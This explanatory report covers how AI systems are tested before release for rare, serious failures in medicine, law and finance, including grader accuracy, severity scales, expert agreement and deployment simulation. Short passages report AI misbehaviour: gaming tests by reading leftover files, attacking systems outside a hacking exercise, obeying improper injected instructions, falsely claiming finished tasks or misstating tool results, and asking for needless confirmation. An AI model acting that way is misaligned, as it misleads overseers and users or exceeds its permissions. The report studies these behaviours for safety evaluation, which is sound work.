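# Testing AI systems for rare, serious failures before release in medicine, law and finance

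## What a test for the worst one percent measures

Companies sell AI systems that answer clinicians' drug questions, draft legal documents and summarise company accounts. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. Before releasing a new version, the vendor normally runs it on a set of test questions, grades the answers and reports an average, say 94% correct. A hospital can learn little from that figure about the errors it fears most. The other 6% could be clumsy phrasing, or they could include a dose ten times too high once in every few thousand answers. Testing for rare, serious failures is meant to find out, before release, how often errors such as the tenfold overdose happen.

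A *critical failure* is an output whose likely harm reaches a severity level that the vendor set before testing. The *failure rate* is the share of outputs that are critical failures across a stated population of uses. A rate of one in a thousand across everything hospital pharmacists ask means something different from the same rate across paediatric dosing questions. The system tested is a *release candidate*, the exact version that would ship, including its model, instructions, retrieval sources, tools and settings.

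### One dosing question, from input to report

An *evaluation harness* is the software and procedure that runs a system on test cases, grades the outputs and reports the result. In a fictional example, a nurse asks for the dose of a drug for a child who weighs 20 kg. The hospital's drug reference gives 10 mg per kilogram, so the right answer is 200 mg. The test case contains the question, the reference answer and a grading rule, such as that any dose above 400 mg is a critical failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls such a test case a task and describes a good task as one that two experts, working independently, would grade the same way.

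The harness starts the release candidate in a clean environment and sends it the question by the same route as a real nurse's question. The candidate searches the drug reference, passes the text it finds to the model and returns an answer. Each such attempt is called a *trial*. The harness saves a full record of the trial, called the *transcript*, which includes the question, the retrieved passages, any calls to other software and the final answer. If the candidate can also act, for example by placing a draft order in the patient's record, the harness also checks the *outcome*, the state of that record after the trial. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking system that says a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. In the dosing case, the answer might say 200 mg while the draft order says 2,000 mg, and checking only the text would miss the error.

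The *grader*, which can be a person, a program or a language model, then labels the output as a critical failure or not. If the output is a bare number, a few lines of code can compare the dose with 400 mg. If it is a paragraph with conditions, such as halving the dose if the kidneys are weak, such simple code doesn't work, and the vendor needs a pharmacist or a second language model with written grading instructions. The harness repeats the process for every case, usually with several trials each, and reports something like "3 critical failures in 2,000 trials", with a margin of uncertainty. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says evaluators should also keep the complete logs, the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and every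 setting. Without these records, nobody can later establish which system the number describes.

A grader can miss critical failures or flag acceptable outputs, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of true critical failures that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If ten of 1,000 outputs are critical failures and a grader flags eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If it passes 891 of the 990 acceptable outputs, its specificity is 90%. It wrongly flags the other 99, which brings its total to 107 flags, more than ten times the true number of failures.

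The test environment can also cause failures or hide them. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading files left over from earlier trials, so each trial should start without those files. A shortage of computer memory can make many trials fail at once. Ten failures with one shared cause in the test environment are closer to one observation than to ten, and they provide almost no evidence of how the product will behave in a hospital.

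### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At ordinary settings, the nurse can ask the same question twice and get different answers. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

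In practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to traffic on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up long sums. The order matters because computers round as they add. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. These rounding differences slightly change the model's probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. So the dose the model tells a nurse to give can depend, in a small way, on how many other people are using the service. The same multiplication on the same chip gave identical results a thousand times in a row, so Thinking Machines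 rejects the common view that the main cause is parallel processors finishing in random order.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been trained to refuse them. When the software chose the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The number of samples also affected how models compared. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe beyond about 1,000.

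The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the grader was itself a language model. With 10,000 attempts per request, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once. False alarms probably don't explain the whole effect, since the same grader produced a figure as low as 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The requests were also deliberate attempts at misuse, not routine clinical questions, so the percentages may not carry over to medicine or law. But in those fields too, one acceptable answer to a question is weak evidence about the next answer to the same question.

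The underlying quantity is *query risk*, the probability that one fixed input produces a critical failure when the system answers it afresh. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) earlier called the same idea elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If $Q(c)$ is the query risk of input $c$, the failure rate is the average of $Q(c)$ over the population of inputs, weighted by how often users send each one. If a dosing question has a query risk of 1% and nurses ask it 200 times, the chance that every answer is free of critical failure is $0.99^{200}$, about 13%. A fixed input must keep the exact wording, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could shift its query risk by several orders of magnitude.

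### Why the whole release candidate goes on the test bench

A buyer who reuses a vendor's scores for the language model alone may miss failures caused by the rest of the system. The retrieval step may fetch the adult dosing table for a child, or an instruction to be brief may lead the model to drop a warning about kidney function. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper with authors at GovTech Singapore and Berkeley, cites one study in which adding retrieval made language models less safe, and two in which small changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions) or to its length did the same. The choice of hosting company can also matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

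Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after a researcher fixed grading errors and unclear tasks and ran the same model in a less restrictive software wrapper. One of the errors was that a grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Since both the test and the wrapper changed, the two scores don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

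IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends "output testing", which treats the finished application, with all safeguards in place, as a black box and judges its outputs. If the outputs are poor, testers then check single components to find the cause. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's national AI safety institute, calls for giving evaluators the same access as users, with the real tools, filters and stored conversation history, in an environment isolated from live systems. A test result therefore applies to only one release candidate. Changing the model, the prompt or the drug reference creates a new candidate, for which the old failure rate is at best a guess.

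### Estimating a rate and stopping an output

People say that testing should "catch" bad outputs, which can mean two different things. A *release evaluation* tests a release candidate to estimate how often it fails across a given set of uses, and this estimate informs the decision to ship it. An *output gate* checks each output while the system is in use and releases it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

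In a release evaluation, questions can come with reference answers, and a pharmacist can spend ten minutes on a hard case because no patient is waiting. A gate usually has no reference answer for the question just typed and has to decide in seconds. Finding ten critical failures in a release evaluation doesn't protect anyone by itself, because those outputs never reached a patient and a fix for those ten questions may not prevent failures on questions that nobody thought to include.

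A gate, like a grader, has a sensitivity and a specificity. At the values from the earlier example, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a gate screening 1,000 outputs with ten critical failures holds back eight of the failures and lets two through. It also holds back 99 acceptable answers that somebody must now review or do without. The candidate's failure rate is 1% without the gate and 0.2% among all requests with it. Both figures are useful, and a vendor who quotes one should say which. IMDA's method provides for both, since its output tests include the safeguards and its component tests examine output filters separately.

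Monitoring after launch examines real traffic, which no test set fully reproduces. Its drawback, according to Anthropic's guide, is that problems reach users before the vendor learns of them. That is tolerable for a misspelt product name, but not for a tenfold overdose, which is the kind of failure that testing before release is meant to prevent.

### Three meanings of "the worst one percent"

A request to "test the worst one percent" could mean three things, and a vendor can satisfy one without providing any information about the other two.

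The "worst one percent" may mean the most harmful 1% of a system's outputs. Every system has such a group, however good it is, so a test can only sensibly measure how harmful those outputs are. For an excellent system, they might be answers that ramble.

"The worst one percent" may mean a critical-failure rate of 1%, so that one output in a hundred crosses the severity threshold. The actual rate depends on the system and could just as well be zero or 5%. At a 1% rate, a system that gives 10,000 answers a day produces about 100 critical failures daily. Much lower rates still lead to failures at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average.

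The worst one percent can also mean the 1% of inputs with the highest query risk, which ranks questions rather than answers. Two systems can both have a failure rate of 1% but distribute their failures differently. In the first, every question has a query risk of 1%. In the second, one question in 100 fails every time and the rest never fail. A test that asks each question once will find about the same number of failures in both. With the first system, a nurse who asks again will almost always get a safe answer, but the vendor has no list of bad questions to repair. Asking again is useless with the second, but repeating each test question a few times would quickly show which ones are bad.

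Jones and colleagues measure these separately. *Worst-query risk* is the highest query risk among *n* inputs. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose query risk exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of *n* inputs, each answered once, produces the failure, or $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-Q(c_i))$. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input looks dangerous, because small risks add up over many users.

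### Measuring how bad the tail is

For the most harmful 1% of outputs, two statistics are in common use. Both need a numerical harm scale, here one from 0 to 100. The *99th percentile of harm* is the lowest score that at least 99% of outputs do not exceed. The *worst-1% mean* is the average harm among the most harmful 1% of outputs. Finance calls the percentile value-at-risk, and the worst-1% mean conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall at 99%. If $q(t)$ is the harm score at quantile $t$, the worst-1% mean is

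$$\frac{1}{0.01}\int_{0.99}^{1} q(t)\,dt,$$

which for 1,000 outputs is just the average of the ten highest scores.

Three invented systems, each with 1,000 outputs, show how much the statistics can differ. In the last column, a critical failure is any output that scores 50 or more.

| System | Harm scores | Average | 99th percentile | Worst-1% mean | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on every output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
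| B | 0 on 990, 100 on ten | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| C | 0 on 980, 50 on twenty | 1 | 50 | 50 | 2% |

These systems all have the same average score. Ranking them by the 99th percentile is worse than using the average, because it puts B ahead of A. Exactly 99% of B's outputs score 0, so its 99th percentile is 0 and doesn't reflect the ten disasters. One more disaster would raise it to 100. The mean of the worst 1% of outputs is 1 for A and 100 for B, which matches what a hospital would care about. C fails twice as often as B but half as badly, and whether that is better depends on what the scores represent.

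The worst-1% mean can also hide failures much rarer than one in a hundred, because it averages them with harmless outputs. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, one of which scores 100 and the rest 0. Its worst 1% is 100 outputs with an average harm of 1, the same as for system A, which never hurt anyone. If the feared event happens once in 10,000 answers, the vendor needs to estimate the failure rate itself, or the average harm in a much smaller share of the worst outputs.

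*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) brought this way of ranking from finance into language-model testing. The researchers compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how well each output matched the expected one. They converted each measure to a percentile across all models and merged the eight into one score per output, with higher scores being better. Their tail value at risk is the average score among the lowest-scoring fraction *p* of outputs. One model ranks above another if its tail average is at least as high for every *p* from near zero up to the whole set, and economists have shown that any risk-averse chooser would then prefer it. With real data, each model often has the higher average at some values of *p*, so the researchers ranked models by how large the violations of this condition were.

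Nitsure and colleagues wanted to replace mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats its rivals and ignores by how much it loses. Flan-T5 came 6th of 12 by win rate but was the riskiest model by tail value at risk. That is good evidence that a model can rank respectably overall and still have a bad tail. It is weaker evidence for tail measures, because Flan-T5 also came near the bottom when they compared whole distributions percentile by percentile, and when ChatGPT did the scoring. Much of the problem seems to come from counting wins. In a second experiment, on toxic text from five models, the percentile ranking and the tail ranking mostly agreed. The "harm" in the 12-model comparison was poor instruction-following, which is very different from recommending a wrong dose.

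*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether the shape of the tail, roughly how quickly extreme scores thin out, separates models that already match on their average and on their worst-tenth mean. Shape did not separate them in a test with 30,000 prompts for each of four models, although only one pair of models matched closely enough for a fair comparison. In a pilot study of one model with and without added noise, the two conditions differed in shape by 0.28 at 2,000 prompts, well above the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest difference worth reporting. At 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot estimates used the top 100 outputs in each condition, which is still ten times as many as the ten outputs used to calculate a worst-1% mean from 1,000.

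Zhou's data also show that a harm scale can fail to separate very different outputs near its top. The toxicity grader gave 0.9956 to a fictional murder threat, 0.9951 to a football supporter's rant and 0.9978 to a quoted quarrel full of swearing. When a grader treats such different outputs as equally bad, the mean of the worst 1% is less informative about the outputs it is meant to measure.

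## Deciding what counts as a critical failure

In the dosing example, any answer above 400 mg was a critical failure. Whoever sets such a rule can easily get it wrong. This one has no lower limit, so an answer of 20 mg, a tenth of the right dose, would pass, even though underdosing an antibiotic that much could kill a child with meningitis. A vendor needs to find such gaps before it looks at any of the release candidate's outputs, because afterwards everyone involved knows which definition would let the product ship.

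### From users' decisions to written rules

The vendor first lists the decisions that users make based on the system's output. A nurse decides how much of a drug to draw up and whether to call a doctor. A lawyer decides which cases to cite and when to file, and an investor decides what to buy. For each decision, the vendor lists the harms that could follow if the output were wrong or incomplete, including harms to patients and clients who never see it. The vendor then sorts the harms into severity levels and decides which level counts as critical. The levels should reflect the harm to people rather than the size of the error in the text, because a one-letter misspelling can be harmless or can change one drug's name into another's.

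The last step is to write rules that two strangers would apply the same way, and most of the effort goes into borderline examples. Suppose a dose is a critical failure if it is more than twice the reference dose or less than half of it. One answer gives the correct 10 mg per kilogram but a total of 2,000 mg, which is more than twice the correct total. That should probably count, because a busy nurse may read only the total. Another answer gives 2,000 mg, then gives the correct total in the next sentence. Experts could reasonably disagree about that one, so the vendor should write down how to classify it.

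*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, recommends much the same order for exams. The examiner fixes the rubric, a written list of grading criteria, before grading starts. If a criterion proves defective, the examiner issues a new version and regrades every affected script. The rubric should also define "cardinal errors", mistakes that can fail a script on their own. Nagl cites a Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which AI systems wrote three judgments for the entrance exam to a public-procurement appeals chamber. The exam committee failed all three for cardinal errors, with 8 to 37 points. A language model that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 out of 100. Nobody tested whether a written rule on cardinal errors would have brought the model's scores into line with the committee's.

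### A scale that hospitals already use

Medicine has an established scale for one kind of error. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP (2022), publishes an index with nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
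| D | The patient needed monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | The error may have contributed to death |

A reviewer classifies an error by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the child in the example receives 2,000 mg, stops breathing and recovers after a night on a ventilator. An error occurred, it reached her, she did not die, she was harmed and she needed treatment to stay alive, so the error is category H. If she had not needed the ventilator, the reviewer would then ask whether the harm was permanent (G) and, if not, whether it led to or prolonged a hospital stay (F). Because a case with full recovery after life-saving treatment (H) ranks as more severe than one with permanent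 hearing loss (G), a vendor may prefer to merge the two categories.

The council designed the index to rate harm that has already happened, but a test output has not harmed anyone. Hospital researchers have dealt with this by rating likely harm instead. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* adapted the index to rate how likely an error would have been to cause harm if nobody had intercepted it. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three outside specialists assumed that every error had reached the patient, which removed categories A and B. A vendor can rate a release candidate's outputs in the same way.

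### Four levels for three fields

Nine categories are probably too many for quick, consistent labelling. Nagl reports that finer scales lower agreement between graders, although coarser ones lose information. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) used four physician-defined levels, each tied to an action: no expert review, optional review, required review or a complete rewrite. For law and finance, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had professionals choose one of six severity levels for each grading criterion before giving it a number. Those levels mix harm with the quality of the answer, so they would need adapting.

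An invented four-level scale for all three fields could look like this.

| Level | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No likely harm | Rounds a dose of 198 mg to 200 mg | Misspells a judge's name | Rounds revenue of $41.96 million to $42 million |
| 2. Minor harm, easily put right | Omits a warning about mild nausea | Gives the wrong page of a real precedent, which costs an hour | Puts the wrong quarter on an internal chart |
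| 3. Serious harm, but recoverable | Gives a triple dose that keeps a child in hospital overnight | Invents a precedent, and the court fines the lawyer | Misstates profit tenfold in a published report |
| 4. Severe or permanent harm | Tells a man with a heart attack to rest at home | Gives a filing deadline a week late, and the client loses the right to sue | Advises a pensioner to put all her savings into one risky bond |

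A vendor using this scale might set the critical level at 3. The financial levels also need to account for the client's wealth, since a loss of $20,000 is negligible for a bank but may ruin a pensioner. Defining these levels by the share of the client's wealth at risk would do this.

### Rules for what an answer leaves out

A missing instruction to call an ambulance is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong dose, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models that grade clinical notes. Yet omissions may be the larger problem in medicine. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 24 AI systems on consultation cases and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The true share may be lower, because their grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.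 *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from statements separately in six models. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model's mean for harmful statements exceeded 0.61.

Wu and colleagues listed the possible actions for each case in advance so that they could grade omissions. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as harm, as does recommending one rated 3 or less. The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing, which would get a perfect score under a rule that penalised only wrong statements. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems tested.

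A rule that counts an omission as a critical failure has to state when it applies and what would satisfy it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has a grading category, "missing emergency trigger", for answers that lack the warning signs or emergency referral that the case requires. A vendor might require that if a user reports chest pain and sweating, the answer must tell them to call an ambulance before it offers anything else, and specify that "see your doctor soon" is not enough. For a legal product, the rule might require any answer about a possible claim to mention the filing deadline. Every answer leaves something out, so such rules should cover only omissions that could change what the user does.

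### Who checks the output, and how likely the harm is

An invented precedent in a legal draft is level 2 if a lawyer looks up every citation and loses ten minutes, but level 3 or worse if a member of the public files the draft without a lawyer. The scale therefore has to specify who will use the output and what checking they will do, but it shouldn't depend on the check always working. Wu and colleagues point out that people come to trust a system that is usually right, and that an incomplete answer looks like a complete one. It is safer to label each output as if nobody will catch the error, as the two hospital studies did, and to record separately what check exists and how often it succeeds. The labels then remain valid if a customer later drops the check.

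Experts should also rate a harm's severity and its likelihood separately. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, pharmacists rated severity with the NCC MERP index and probability with the Nesbit score. Suppose one answer carries a one-in-1,000 risk of a fatal allergic reaction and another will almost certainly cause a day of stomach pain. If experts gave each answer a single rating, they might call both "moderate", and nobody could later distinguish the two risks from the ratings. With separate ratings, the vendor can define "likely harm" precisely, for example as at least a 1% chance of level 4 harm or a 10% chance of level 3. It can also see whether two experts disagree about severity or only about likelihood.

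### Two experts, one label

Two experts should label each output without seeing each other's answers. They need practice first, preferably on outputs from an older version of the product. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists reviewed the same patient records and discussed their differences until they agreed well on severity, and only then worked alone. Their measure of agreement was *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

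$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each rater flagged outputs at random at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pharmacists had to reach at least 0.76 on severity.

Correcting for chance matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose two pharmacists label 1,000 outputs.

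| | B flags a critical failure | B passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| A flags a critical failure | 5 | 10 |
| A passes the output | 10 | 975 |

The two raters agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, but they disagree on 20 of the 25 outputs that at least one of them flagged. Each flags 1.5% of outputs, so chance agreement is $0.015^2+0.985^2=0.970$, and kappa is $(0.980-0.970)/(1-0.970)$, or 0.32 using unrounded values. On the usual scale for interpreting kappa, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, that is "fair", the second-lowest level.

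Kappa can also understate agreement. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got the top score. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls kappa unstable in such cases and adds a statistic from the same family as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For rare failures, this alternative may be more misleading than kappa. AC1 for the two pharmacists is 0.98, which mostly reflects the 975 outputs that neither flagged. A vendor should also publish the four counts (both flagged, only the first, only the second, neither), which here show that when one pharmacist flagged an output, the other did so only a third of the time.

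### How well experts agree in practice

In most recent studies, professionals grading AI answers agree only moderately with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging correctness reached average kappas of 0.56 to 0.66, depending on which model wrote the answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians rating safety reached 0.47. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.64 among attorneys checking legal research against written criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues found 0.59 among legal and financial experts. Agreement was higher, at 0.78, among Wu and colleagues' physicians, who checked which listed actions an answer contained.

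Most of these figures cover ordinary criteria, and agreement on the dangerous cases may be worse. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect consistency, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one main reason was professional philosophy, as some gave priority to immediate safety and others to keeping the person engaged. Averaging a 1 and a 5 from such raters gives a 3, which represents neither view, so the vendor has to choose a position and put it in the rules.

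Specific rules seem to help graders agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians using a structured suicide-risk rubric reached agreement of about 0.77, although on different conversations and with a different statistic. Nagl's review includes a German mock exam in which the spread between correctors' grades was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one.

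### Settling disagreements

Someone still has to decide the 20 disputed outputs, and the tie-break rule can matter more than anything else in the procedure. The two pharmacists' labels give a failure rate of 2.5% if one flag is enough and 0.5% if both must flag. Published studies differ on which rule to use. Wu and colleagues called a harm severe only when all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level, while *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) took the more severe of two labels.

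A better way is adjudication, in which the two raters discuss each dispute and a third expert decides if they can't agree. The pharmacists in the hospital-wide medication reviews worked this way. The vendor can then use each decision, with its reasons, as a new borderline example, provided it rechecks earlier labels against that example.

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, show how much adjudication can change critical-error rates. Three radiologists reviewed each report, and more than 80% of the errors they flagged were spotted by only one of them. Three senior radiologists then reviewed every report that anyone had flagged as critical. The critical-error rate fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for AI reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for radiologists' reports, so the AI's rate went from about one and a half times the radiologists'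 rate to about two and a half times. The senior panel saw only flagged reports, so an error that all three first readers had missed could not be counted. Sending the panel a random sample of unflagged reports as well would give some idea of how many such errors there are.

### One weighted score or a limit for each level

After labeling errors by severity, a vendor can combine the levels into one score or set a separate limit for each. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. A single score makes two candidate systems easy to compare, and it uses minor errors, which are common enough to measure with a modest test. It also counts the harm from a system that never fails critically but often makes moderate errors.

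The drawback is that, with those weights, 240 mild errors count the same as ten severe ones, and few hospitals would consider them equally bad. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable rankings, not because anyone had measured a severe harm as 24 times worse than a mild one. Good content can also offset harm. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, subtracts points for harmful content and divides the total by the points available for good content. An answer that earns all 40 available points and loses 10 for a dangerous dose still scores 75%.

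How failure is defined can greatly change how good a system looks. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the weighted points, but only 42.9% of its answers met every criterion and had valid citations. Points also may not rank answers reliably. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had attorneys grade AI answers written at three intended quality levels. Rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the intended order, compared with 0.91 when attorneys picked the better of two answers. Rubrics might work better on real answers, which may differ in less uniform ways.

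Separate limits, such as at most one level 4 failure in 10,000 outputs and one level 3 failure in 1,000, prevent this kind of trade and give a hospital figures it can understand. However, they make the boundaries between levels matter more, since one disputed label can decide whether a candidate passes, and checking the strictest limit takes by far the most test cases. Separate limits are still better for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, because well-phrased answers can't make up for a fatal dose, however many there are. The weighted score is more useful for choosing between candidates that have already met the limits.

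## Gathering test cases that resemble real use

A limit of one level 4 failure in 10,000 outputs means little until the vendor says which questions led to those outputs. If the makers of the dosing assistant take every test question from a pharmacology textbook, they won't learn how often it fails on the questions nurses actually ask. A nurse on a night shift may leave out the child's weight, misspell the drug and paste in half a chart.

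A vendor can gather test cases by sampling recorded use, asking experts to write cases, systematically varying known cases, or running software that searches for inputs that cause failure. All four methods can find failures, but only sampling recorded use gives a fairly direct estimate of how often they occur.

### Which sources give a rate

Suppose nurses asked an earlier version of the assistant 60,000 questions last month. The vendor tests the release candidate on 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and it fails critically on three. Its estimated critical failure rate on last month's questions is therefore 0.15%, and this estimate should hold next month if nurses keep asking similar things. A random sample will contain few questions about premature babies, which is one reason to sample rare topics like this separately.

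Experts can write cases for dangers that nobody has met yet, such as those of a drug that goes on sale next month. The share of these cases that a system fails doesn't show how often it would fail in real use, because experts tend to pick hard cases and nobody knows how often real users ask anything like them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, also points out that hand-written tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to write down. A vendor could weight each type of case by how often it comes up in practice, but would still have to assume that the experts' versions are about as hard as the real ones.

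Systematic variation starts from a known case and changes one detail at a time, such as the child's weight, the unit or the spelling of the drug. It can show what a failure depends on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, includes an example from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and watched for attacks on systems outside the exercise. It found 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and two in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. To turn these rates into a failure rate for a product, a vendor would need to know how often customers use each wording.

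In an automated search, a program (usually another language model) writes an input, reads the output, revises the input and tries again. This is a good way to find failures that no expert would think of, but it doesn't by itself show how often they would occur in real use. If a search finds a tenfold overdose on its 400th attempt, that rate of 1 in 400 mostly reflects how good the search is, unless the vendor can correct for how it chose its inputs.

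The same is true when people revise the tests. OpenAI repeatedly reworked one test until it drew out bad behaviour, and its GPT-5.6 Sol model then followed improper instructions from a simulated message board in 52% of runs. A monitor flagged serious misconduct by the same model in 0.135% of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks. The two tests cover different behaviour, so the ratio between these rates is meaningless, but the 52% would still be a very poor forecast of the model's behaviour in daily use.

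### Replaying real conversations

The conversations on record are with an old version of the product, and the vendor wants to know about a new one. *Deployment simulation* deals with this by replaying recorded conversations to the release candidate and grading its new answers. In June 2026, a team at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described the method in five steps:

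1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how often it will happen after release.
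5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is what makes the method checkable, since a vendor that publishes "12 per 100,000" can turn out to be wrong.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using a language model to grade. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

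The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real outcomes the next day, so they made both sets of forecasts without knowing the real outcomes, although the revised set was not produced entirely before release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

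### How well the forecasts did

Knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Across three releases, the rate of a harmful-content category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven (54%).

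The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and one category accounts for part of the gap. Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. In that category, the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any version, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

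The forecasts of actual rates were usually roughly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

The assumption that nothing would change was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it had no advantage on the registered overall score. Many rates had barely moved, so the previous rate was a strong forecast. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so the simulation can't be reserved for those.

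A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how widely the quality varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

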